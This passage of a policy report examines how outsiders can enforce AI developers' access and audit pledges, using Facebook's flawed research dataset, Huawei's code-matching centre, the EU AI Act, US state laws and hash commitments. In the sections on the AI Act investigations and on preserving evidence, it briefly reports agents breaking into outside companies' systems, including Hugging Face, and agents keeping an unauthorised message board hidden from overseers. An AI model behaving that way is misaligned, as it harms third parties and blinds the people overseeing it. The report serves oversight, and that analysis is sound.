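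This was fair to the researchers but put little pressure on Facebook. If Facebook missed the deadline, the project would close and fewer people would be asking for the data. Similarly, an auditor would put little pressure on Larkfield by threatening to stop asking if it didn't open its weights by Friday. In the keep-or-break condition, F was about zero, so Facebook risked only its reputation.

Even the damage to Facebook's reputation was open to interpretation. In a joint statement, Social Science One and Facebook thanked the funders for their work over a "planned one year term" and promised that access would continue. Someone who read only that statement could have thought the funders were leaving on schedule. By December Social Science One was blunter, complaining in its *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* (2019) that after 18 months Facebook had not provided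 "anything approaching adequate data access".

The main dataset came out in February 2020, more than four months after the deadline. It covered 38 million web links that people had publicly shared more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019, according to infoDOCKET's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research*. It broke down views and interactions by month, country, age and gender, and in the United States also by the politics of the pages users followed (Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues, 2020, *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set*).

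Facebook had processed about a billion gigabytes of raw data to make the dataset. AlgorithmWatch mistakenly said Facebook was releasing that much, which shows how easily a large figure can make access look more extensive than it is.

### The missing half

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the American data covered only users whose political leanings it could detect. This left out roughly half of its users in the country.

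Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had found the discrepancy. ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* reported that he compared the researchers' dataset with figures on top posts that Facebook had released separately that August. Facebook blamed a technical error and said it had told the affected partners.

A few weeks before Facebook's admission, Allen and colleagues had published a study of bias in the same dataset without finding the error. They found that its threshold of 100 public shares made fake news look more common than it was. They could study the threshold because Facebook had disclosed it, but they had no way of knowing about the missing users. According to their *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, they and a team at Facebook each redid the analysis on corrected data and got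 matching results.

To see why the error was hard to notice, suppose 4% of the links seen by politically active users are false, compared with 1% for everyone else, and the two groups are the same size and see the same number of links. The true average is 2.5%, but researchers with only the first group's data will report 4%. A second team checking their work with the same data will also get 4%, so the mistake will look like a confirmed result.

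There is no good evidence that Facebook left the users out on purpose. If it was an accident, a company acting in good faith can supply bad data for two years, so outsiders need a way to check the data even when they trust the company. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Werdmuller, 2021) quotes one of the academics, Cody Buntain, who concluded that they "should have demanded more effort to show validity in the data".

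In December 2019 the European advisers of Social Science One (2019), including Giglietto, warned that all findings depended on trusting that platforms had supplied complete and accurate data. They called for independent auditors to verify the data.

### When access became a duty

Since 2023 the European Union's Digital Services Act has required very large online platforms to give qualified researchers access to publicly accessible data so they can study risks to society. From 29 October 2025 researchers could also apply for data that isn't public. A platform that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Verdict, and the European Commission can add periodic penalties until the platform complies.

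The Commission first fined a platform under the Act in December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million for several breaches, including its treatment of researchers. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that X had applied restrictive eligibility rules, delayed its reviews of applications and set tight quotas. X had also barred researchers from scraping (collecting public posts automatically). Under the decision, platforms can't use prices to restrict research, turn researchers away because of their affiliation or location, or use contracts to ban scraping.

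The right to scrape is particularly useful because it lets researchers compare what they collect with what the platform supplies, much as Giglietto compared two sets of Facebook's figures.

Enforcement has been slow. The Commission accepted X's compliance plan on 16 July 2026 and gave the company six months to carry it out, followed by an independent audit. X has until January 2027 to meet a duty that began in 2023. National regulators, who advise the Commission through a board, had judged the plan insufficient because of its audit measures. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) says that the Commission responded by clarifying several points X must consider. Still, unlike Facebook in 2018, X has a deadline and a regulator that can fine it again.

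The law has not ended the problem of poor data either. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta, Facebook's parent company, and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access. According to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the companies' burdensome procedures often left researchers with "partial or unreliable data". The finding was not a ruling, and both companies had the right to reply.

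The fine on X also met political resistance. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes how Republicans in the US House of Representatives published the Commission's decision and called it secret censorship. An American administration that shared this view could press Europe to enforce the Act less strictly.

### Huawei's centre in Banbury

Huawei opened its Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an agreement with the British government. Phone companies were installing Huawei's equipment, and the government wanted to manage the risk of relying on a Chinese supplier. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but the people who worked there needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers.

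In 2013 a parliamentary committee discovered that Huawei also ran the centre. The committee had assumed that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was in charge, and called the arrangement "self-policing" (quoted in UK Government, 2013). After a *Review by the National Security Adviser* (2013), the government set up an oversight board in early 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it and had the final say in disagreements, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair.

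### Matching the code to the equipment

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. Huawei sent source code to the centre and binaries to the phone companies. If the binaries weren't built from that source code, inspectors in Banbury could study safe code while London's phone masts ran something else.

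The solution is to compile the source code at the centre and compare the result with the binary that Huawei ships, a test known as binary equivalence. The two files can differ in harmless ways, such as the time of compilation, but inspectors must be able to explain the differences. Even a perfect match shows only that the inspectors have read the right code, not that the code is good.

The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the code. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), staff had extracted the code for the features that British companies had bought. The omission may have been innocent, but without the full code the inspectors could not reproduce the product. In December 2016 Huawei promised to provide the full code and to make every product pass the matching test.

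Huawei kept the first half of that promise early, re-sending all the code three months before the December 2017 deadline. Each new package contained more code than the one it replaced. Matching took much longer, according to the board's annual reports.

| Report | Progress on matching | The board's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Initial work "shows promise" | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | Huawei had sent incomplete code and could not reliably reproduce its own binaries | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
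| 2018 | One product matched; the rest expected by mid-2020 | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | No phone company could install the matched version; checks on three other trial products unfinished | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | Eight builds matched; Huawei promised matching for all official releases from December 2020 | Limited assurance |
| 2021 | Eight builds met the standard during 2020 | No overall improvement in engineering quality |

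The main obstacle was Huawei's disorganised process for building software. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes virtual machines cluttered with leftovers from earlier builds, and compilers that could produce different results from the same code. The centre had reported many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings at the time. By 2019 the centre and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that dealt with Huawei, thought it would be better to rebuild the process than to keep matching products one at a time.

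The NCSC didn't believe the Chinese state had caused the defects. Huawei seems to have been late mainly because it couldn't do what it had promised, and a penalty would not have fixed that quickly. An AI developer could have the same problem if it promised an auditor complete training records and then found it had never kept them.

The centre was useful even before it could match the code. In 2018 it reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies. In 2019 it found flaws so serious that the companies had to take what the board called "extraordinary action". These discoveries gave Britain a fairly good understanding of the defects in Huawei's equipment, which is why the board could offer even limited assurance.

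### What the yearly reports revealed

The board had to report every year, so Huawei could not avoid the subject. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) gave dates for the next products, and anyone could see from the following year's report that the checks were unfinished. The change from "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance" was easy for a minister or journalist to understand. The board, whose members included Huawei executives, adopted its reports unanimously, so the company could hardly dismiss them as hostile.

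But how useful yearly reports are depends on which questions they cover. In 2016 the board called the risks sufficiently mitigated, although the centre had not yet shown that it was reading the right code. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016) mentions that matching was still in development, so a careful reader could have spotted the gap, but the summary gave little reason to look for it.

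The accountants Ernst & Young also audited the centre every year and found no major concerns. They checked whether it was independent of Huawei's headquarters, but the board had excluded the quality of the technical work from the audit's scope. The centre could therefore pass the audit even if the code it had was incomplete. The White House accord's narrow wording on audits creates the same danger.

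### How Huawei lost the 5G market

In January 2020, after two reports had given only limited assurance about Huawei, the government set out restrictions under which phone companies could still use high-risk suppliers. It made the centre's work one of the conditions for using Huawei.

That May the United States tightened its export rules, making it harder for Huawei to use American technology in its products. Huawei had already begun replacing American components, and the NCSC feared that neither it nor the centre could give sufficient assurance about some of the redesigned equipment. On 14 July the government announced that Huawei would be removed from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) attributes the decision to a review of the American rules. Huawei's poor record can't have helped, but missing its matching dates was not the stated reason.

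American sanctions also delayed some of the inspectors' testing tools, because the centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary and was put on the same trade blacklist in 2019. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved it into a separate company that was not on the list.

After the July decision, Huawei had less to gain from finishing the matching work, because proving that its code was genuine would not win back the 5G market. But it still had older equipment in British networks to support, and the board recorded progress "in line with expectations" that year.

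### Facebook and Huawei on the three tests

Huawei's promise was more binding than Facebook's. Huawei wanted to keep selling to British phone companies, and the government expected the centre to operate for as long as Huawei's equipment was in use, so Huawei had a strong reason to fund the centre and hand over code. But no penalty was tied to matching, so it could keep selling equipment while that part of the promise was late. Facebook wasn't selling anything to the researchers and had little to lose by disappointing them until the Digital Services Act introduced fines.

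Huawei's promise was also easier to monitor. Inspectors could compare the source code with the binaries that phone companies had received, so incomplete code would eventually fail to match. Facebook's researchers had a single dataset and no independent record of who should be in it. An auditor who examines an AI model needs a comparison like the one Huawei's inspectors could make, to be sure that customers are using the same model. This should be easier than it was for Huawei, since a developer can run the same weights file that the auditor examined, and a digital fingerprint can show whether the file has changed.

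Neither promise was well protected against postponement. When Facebook missed its deadline, the funders would leave by default, while Huawei could miss a date and be given another. The government could have let phone companies install only the versions that the centre had matched to the source code, so that Huawei would have lost sales with every month of delay. But a strict rule would also have blocked urgent security fixes until the centre had checked them, so it would have needed an emergency exception with a deadline for matching the fix afterwards.

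## Laws that turn access into a duty in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to an AI model whether or not the developer ever promised it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for refusing. Facebook, by contrast, paid no fine for missing its funders' deadline in 2019. American law mostly depends on what the developer has promised. It can punish a company for breaking a promise that it published, made to investors or signed, but apart from a new audit law in Illinois, it seldom requires a company to give outsiders access.

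### The Commission's right to examine a model

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Under the Commission's *Article 92*, the office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is obeying the Act if the information it has already requested isn't enough. It may also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate risks to the EU as a whole, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

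A case would normally go through these steps:

1. The AI Office asks the developer for documents and information. The Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading answer.
2. The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards.
3. After the office has consulted a board of member states' representatives, the Commission requests access. The request has to give the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.
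4. The developer gives access to officials or to independent experts whom the Commission appoints.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), issued in July, lets the Commission ask for access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, and for the ability to change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, which Sam Altman voluntarily offered outside evaluators two months later. The developer may have to switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators were doing, so that the test questions stay secret.

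When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous twelve months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert, which is probably necessary because the people with the most experience testing advanced models usually got it by working with developers. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

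The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lawyer told The Next Web that blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own", even if the developer has broken no other rule. If Larkfield has a turnover of €10 billion, it risks a fine of up to €300 million. The Commission would notice a refusal immediately, so if access would cost Larkfield €100 million, it gains by refusing only if it expects a fine of less than that.

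A developer that waits for a friendlier Commission also takes a risk. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years (longer if the case goes to court). A developer can ask for an extension before a deadline passes, but it must give reasons, and the Commission must consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

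The Act does much less to stop the Commission from delaying. Nothing in Article 92 obliges the AI Office to evaluate any model by any date, whereas American audit inspectors had to decide at least once a year whether China was obstructing them. The Office might hold back because it lacks staff or fears a trade dispute. The Next Web reports that Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. A developer that expects such threats to work will consider the 3% fine less likely than the Act suggests.

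There is a little evidence that the Commission's enforcement powers help secure access even before it uses them. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months, and Anthropic agreed in June 2026, shortly before the Commission could start imposing fines. The prospect of fines may have helped, but Anthropic had already given Britain's AISI access to Mythos in April without that threat.

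The Commission can also turn a developer's own offer into a duty. If a developer under investigation offers to reduce a serious risk, Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission make that commitment binding and drop the matter. It can reopen proceedings if the developer breaks the commitment. For example, Larkfield might promise the Commission, which has the power to fine it, that it will admit an outside evaluator before each release.

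### What the code of practice adds

The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, but leaves much of the method to a voluntary code of practice. Most of the leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta did not, according to Euronews (2026). Following the code is a recognised way for signatories to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers have to show compliance by other means.

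Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model's serious risks, in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation only if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 working days. A developer that finds nobody must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

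The first exception avoids needless testing of trivial updates, but the developer itself makes the comparison. Larkfield, which called its new system an "update" to get out of an earlier promise, could make a similar argument here. It could also exploit the second exception by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept, such as three days of access and no right to publish, and then reporting that nobody suitable had applied. The AI Office could challenge either claim, but probably only after the release.

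After a model's release, the code also commits signatories to giving an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the EU market, including its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The "similarly safe" exception applies too.

How much access an evaluator gets depends on the meaning of "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues note that under the code it can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", and they match these three standards to their Access Levels. On their reading, black-box access would be enough for a minor update, while a model whose abilities have jumped suddenly might need white-box access. But this is a proposal by researchers, and a developer could argue that black-box access is best practice for any model.

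### The expected investigations and the research exemption

The AI Office's first test came from the incidents in the summer of 2026, when models being evaluated at OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. More than 30 developers received requests of some kind.

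On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

The companies have a possible defence, because the Act doesn't apply to "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market (MLex, 2026). Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a developer uses for research before putting them on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, calls the Act "product legislation". On this view, the Commission can inspect only the models that a company has put on the market.

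The Commission disagrees. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes it as saying that the duties run "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the models broke into real companies. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which poorly describes an escape that nobody intended.

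The Commission's argument is strongest for a model that the developer later releases, because the developer then has to show that it assessed the risks properly, and much of that work has to happen during training. The argument is weaker for a model that never leaves the company, such as the "internal-only research model" that had the broadest confirmed role in OpenAI's incident, according to the company's technical report. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that even such models may fall under the Act, but no court has settled the question.

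The dispute matters for pre-deployment access because the Commission's clearest right to examine a model begins on the day of release, when a promise of earlier access should already have been kept. The July rules allow urgent orders that stop a developer from putting a model on the market, so the Commission evidently expects to act sooner in some cases. But implementing rules can't extend the Act itself. Until a court settles the question, a voluntary pledge that covers unreleased models offers outsiders access that European law may not provide.

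### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to give any outsider access. A developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. If its framework promised no outside evaluation, the developer could lawfully report that there was none.

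But if a developer's framework does promise access, withholding it violates California's SB 53. The state's attorney general can then seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The White House accord of September 2026 carries no penalty, but its promise of an external auditor could become legally binding in California if a signatory copied that promise into its own framework. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

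New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The final text takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely copies California's law. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It also sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state laws as "substantially harmonized".

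Illinois went further in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that from 1 January 2028 a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law and its internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models and must explain each failure to comply. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

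The Illinois law requires a finished report and some publication, unlike the White House accord, which sets a December deadline for hiring auditors. The developer must also keep the report for the life of the model plus five years. Latham & Watkins note that California and New York have no equivalent duty. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes a similar outside check that companies could adopt voluntarily. It warns that reviews can create security risks and embarrass a company, but suggests that practices from other industries would reduce both problems.

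The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than an hour and $3 million, the Illinois maximum for repeat violations, in less than three. If a thirty-day audit delayed a profitable launch, paying the fine would be much cheaper than waiting. The deterrent is somewhat larger than a single fine, because a prosecutor could allege several violations and a public lawsuit would hurt the company in other ways. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, so auditors and private citizens have no right to sue under it.

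The Illinois audits may also never begin. Trump's administration opposes state regulation of AI developers, and he ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state laws in court. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found no sign by June 2026 that the administration had sued. A draft federal bill that month would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), but House Democrats rejected it within hours. The draft would also have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)), so federal action would not necessarily reduce inspections. Illinois gave developers almost eighteen months to prepare, and a developer that hopes Congress will override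 the state law has a reason to prepare slowly.

### Why enforcement can shrink a promise

A law that enforces whatever a company has written gives the company a reason to commit to less in writing. Suppose Larkfield is choosing between a precise promise ("an auditor will have the weights for thirty days") and a vague one ("we work with outside experts where appropriate"). The precise promise brings 10 more in goodwill, but there is a one-in-five chance that Larkfield will break it. If a breach brings only bad publicity, a loss of 30, the expected loss is 6, and Larkfield makes the precise promise. If the law raises the loss from a breach to 100, the expected loss is 20, and Larkfield chooses the vague one.

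The promises that companies still make after this calculation should be more reliable, since the companies expect to keep them. Outsiders may prefer a few such promises to many empty ones. But they also lose some promises that would have been kept, because a company that made a precise promise without legal risk would still have kept it four times out of five.

The states limit this by listing topics that every framework must cover, so a developer can't leave out third-party assessment, but it can still cover it in a sentence that commits the company to very little. The Illinois audit only partly solves this problem. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the change makes companies demonstrate that their processes work "as intended". An auditor who finds that Larkfield consulted outside experts where Larkfield thought it appropriate will have to report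 that the company complied.

A developer can also amend a promise that becomes inconvenient, as companies did with their earlier pledges. In California and Illinois, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Outsiders no longer have to keep their own copies to notice a change, but the notice can come too late to help them. Larkfield might amend its framework on 1 October, release the model without an audit on 2 October and publish the change on 31 October. An attorney general could argue that the old text still applied on 2 October, but not if Larkfield had published the amendment on 1 October.

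Requiring advance notice of changes would give critics time to object, and applying them only to models the developer hasn't started training would make last-minute amendments useless. Such amendments are less of a problem in Europe because the Commission's right to demand access doesn't depend on what the developer has written. Meta, for example, has to let the Commission evaluate its models even though it didn't sign the code of practice.

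### Suing over a misleading promise

A promise made outside any framework can still have legal consequences if it misleads people. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue under it, and it must show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. This is difficult to show for an access pledge, because most people who pay for a chatbot have never heard of one.

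The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2011 Facebook accepted such an order to settle FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises. The order turned those promises into enforceable duties, but almost eight years passed before Facebook agreed, in 2019, to pay $5 billion over alleged violations.

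States have similar laws, and some let private parties sue. California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The attorney general and some local prosecutors can seek penalties. Anyone else can sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice. They can ask a court to stop the practice or order the company to return the money, but they can't claim damages. An organisation may also be able to sue, because the state's Supreme Court accepted in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that staff time spent responding to a practice can count as a loss.

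On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's unfair-practice laws. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they cite the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity and want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits aren't trying to enforce an access pledge. But if the court accepts that dangerous development can be an unfair practice, it might consider a milder order, such as outside inspection, more readily than a halt.

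Statements to investors fall under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, which bans materially misleading statements in connection with the sale of shares. The SEC can sue, and so can investors who bought or sold shares. The investors must show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, that they relied on it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. People who buy shares under a registration statement, the document a company files to offer shares to the public, have an easier case against the company because they don't have to prove intent.

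Breaking a promise isn't securities fraud if the company meant to keep it when it spoke. In private suits, the law also protects many statements about future plans if the company adds meaningful warnings, though not in an initial public offering. Saying nothing is safer still, because the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence violates the securities fraud rule's ban on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Investors may also have no loss to claim, since a developer that skips a thirty-day audit can launch a month earlier, and its share price may rise.

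### Enforcing a contract

A contract avoids most of these difficulties because the other party only has to show that the developer broke it, not that the developer was insincere or misled anyone. But outsiders can't sue over a contract unless the parties intended to give them that right, so the public normally can't enforce a promise made to an auditor.

Damages are also a weak remedy. A court tries to compensate the auditor for its own loss, which may be little more than its fee. The parties can agree in advance on a sum for each day of delay, but American courts won't enforce a sum out of proportion to the loss the parties could expect. A court might therefore refuse to enforce a clause that makes Larkfield pay its auditor $50 million for a missed visit, even though a smaller sum wouldn't deter Larkfield. A court can order a party to perform when money isn't an adequate remedy, and an auditor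 could argue that nothing else can replace inspecting the weights. But the model will already be on sale unless the judge acts within weeks.

Governments can use contracts too, as AISI and CAISI have done with their testing agreements. A government that buys AI services could make access a condition of payment. If the developer then knowingly made false claims about access to get paid by the US government, the False Claims Act would let the government, or a whistleblower suing on its behalf, recover three times the government's loss.

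### One pledge in four documents

Suppose Larkfield promises in March that "an independent auditor will have access to the weights of our next model for thirty days before release". In October it releases the model without giving the auditor access. Its legal position depends on where it made the promise.

| Where the promise appears | Who can sue | What they must show | What they can get | Larkfield's easiest way out |
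|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | The FTC; state attorneys general; in California, people who lost money because of it | The promise was misleading | An order to stop; sometimes refunds or penalties | Show that it meant to keep the promise in March |
| Published safety framework | The state's attorney general | Larkfield didn't follow its framework | Up to $1 million per violation in California | Amend the framework before October |
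| Securities filing | The SEC; investors who traded the shares | The promise was materially misleading; in most private suits, also intent and a loss | Penalties for the SEC; damages for investors | Warn investors that its plans may change |
| Contract with the auditor | The auditor | Larkfield didn't give the access it owed | Damages; possibly an order to give access | Persuade the auditor to accept a later date |

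Now suppose that Larkfield's executives privately decided in May to keep the auditor out, but repeated the promise in June. The blog post and the filing would then put Larkfield at much greater legal risk, because it no longer meant the promise when it repeated it. An email from May might decide a case over either document. The May decision doesn't affect whether Larkfield broke its framework or its contract, since it would have broken both in October anyway.

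Of the four, only the contract offers a realistic chance that the auditor will see the weights, because the other three mainly lead to fines, refunds or damages. But an auditor that hopes for more work from Larkfield may not want to sue, and can quietly agree to a delay. An attorney general doesn't need Larkfield's business, but can't enforce a promise that Larkfield has already deleted from its framework. If Larkfield puts the promise in both the contract and the framework, it can lawfully postpone access only by getting the auditor's consent and publishing an amendment that explains why.

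## Preserving evidence for a later inspection

Larkfield could fully comply with its contract and still leave the auditor little to examine. Suppose it releases a model today and promises to let an auditor study it in two years. By then Larkfield may have withdrawn the model and deleted the logs, and the engineers who trained it may have left.

### What two years can remove

Commercial models don't stay on the market for long. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, examined 8,931 mentions of specific models in medical research papers. In 42% of them, the developer had retired the model before the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.5 sixteen months after releasing it, and OpenAI scheduled GPT-5 for retirement after the same interval, so outside access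 deferred until two years after release would begin after both models' retirement dates.

Retirement ends customers' access, but the developer can still keep the weights. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number. The company promises to preserve the weights of every model it has released, and of any it later puts to significant internal use, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under this policy, in January 2026. The promise is valuable because nobody can recover deleted weights. But it gives outsiders no right to examine the preserved weights, and it doesn't mention training logs or the software needed to run the model.

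A duty to keep released models would also not cover some of the models that matter most. For example, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal model was behind most of the incident, and according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, it was a prototype never meant for release.

Logs can disappear without anyone trying to hide them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages on an unauthorised board since late June. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the affected system to fix a security hole, and OpenAI says this erased the board. The agents soon started another, and its messages survived for the investigators to read.

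Staff who leave can take evidence with them too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts staff interviews among the few checks that need little preparation, but an engineer who has moved to a competitor may be unwilling to talk or bound by a confidentiality agreement. Larkfield could give the auditor a list of everyone who worked on the model and agree now that they may answer the auditor's questions after they leave. Baker and colleagues suggest checking such lists against publications and social media, since a company could omit people who know things it wants to hide.

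### What to keep from the first day

A developer that promises later access should keep the following from the day it makes the promise:

- The weights of each version that customers or staff used, any helpful-only version, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.
- The training data in the order the model saw it, the code, the settings and the random seeds (the starting numbers from which a computer generates its "random" choices).
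- The raw answers from safety tests as well as the scores, including tests that the developer abandoned.
- The software, the chip specifications and enough working hardware to run the model.
- A sample of the model's real use, with the records of decisions to train and release it.

Reproducing a model's answer exactly can also depend on the computing setup, which is easy to overlook. A computer that rounds its results can get slightly different totals when it adds the same numbers in a different order, and a slight difference can change the next word a model writes. Some models also process several users' requests in one batch, and one user's request can affect how the model handles another's. Baker and colleagues list six such obstacles and think developers can remove all of them, for example by recording the seeds, repeating whole batches and using whole-number arithmetic. Removing them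 can slow the model down, because graphics chips often run faster when they don't have to add numbers in a fixed order.

Storage is fairly cheap. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping a month of user data would add about 0.01% to the cost of processing it. Checkpoints take up more space. If each is 10 terabytes, storing a thousand would take about $450,000 worth of drives at the 2024 price Baker and colleagues use, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model.

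Privacy is a better reason to delete data. Some customers pay for AI services on condition that the developer keeps none of theirs. Baker and colleagues suggest letting large customers keep their own logs, or having the inspector choose a small random sample for the developer to store.

If a developer can't keep something, it should say so at the start. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) proposes a similar rule for scientists who use commercial models. They would publish the model's raw outputs, name an openly available substitute, or state that nobody will be able to repeat the work exactly.

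### Fingerprinting the weights

Keeping a file doesn't prove that it is the original. Larkfield could retrain the model to behave better and give the auditor the improved version two years later. A hash commitment prevents this in four steps:

1. On the day of the promise, Larkfield runs the weights file through a public hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters.
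2. Larkfield sends the string to a third party, which publishes it with the date.
3. At the inspection, Larkfield gives the auditor a file and the auditor runs it through the same function.
4. If the two strings match, the file is the one that Larkfield fingerprinted. If Larkfield has changed even one weight, the new string will look completely different.

Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, or to recover the weights from the fingerprint. Larkfield can therefore publish the fingerprint while keeping the weights secret. Before hashing a short record, Larkfield should add a long random number to it. Otherwise, if the file contains only the word "pass" or "fail", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches.

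If Larkfield has many files, it can use a Merkle tree, which hashes each file, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one string is left. Larkfield deposits only that string. It can later prove that a particular file was among a million by showing about 20 intermediate hashes, without revealing the other files.

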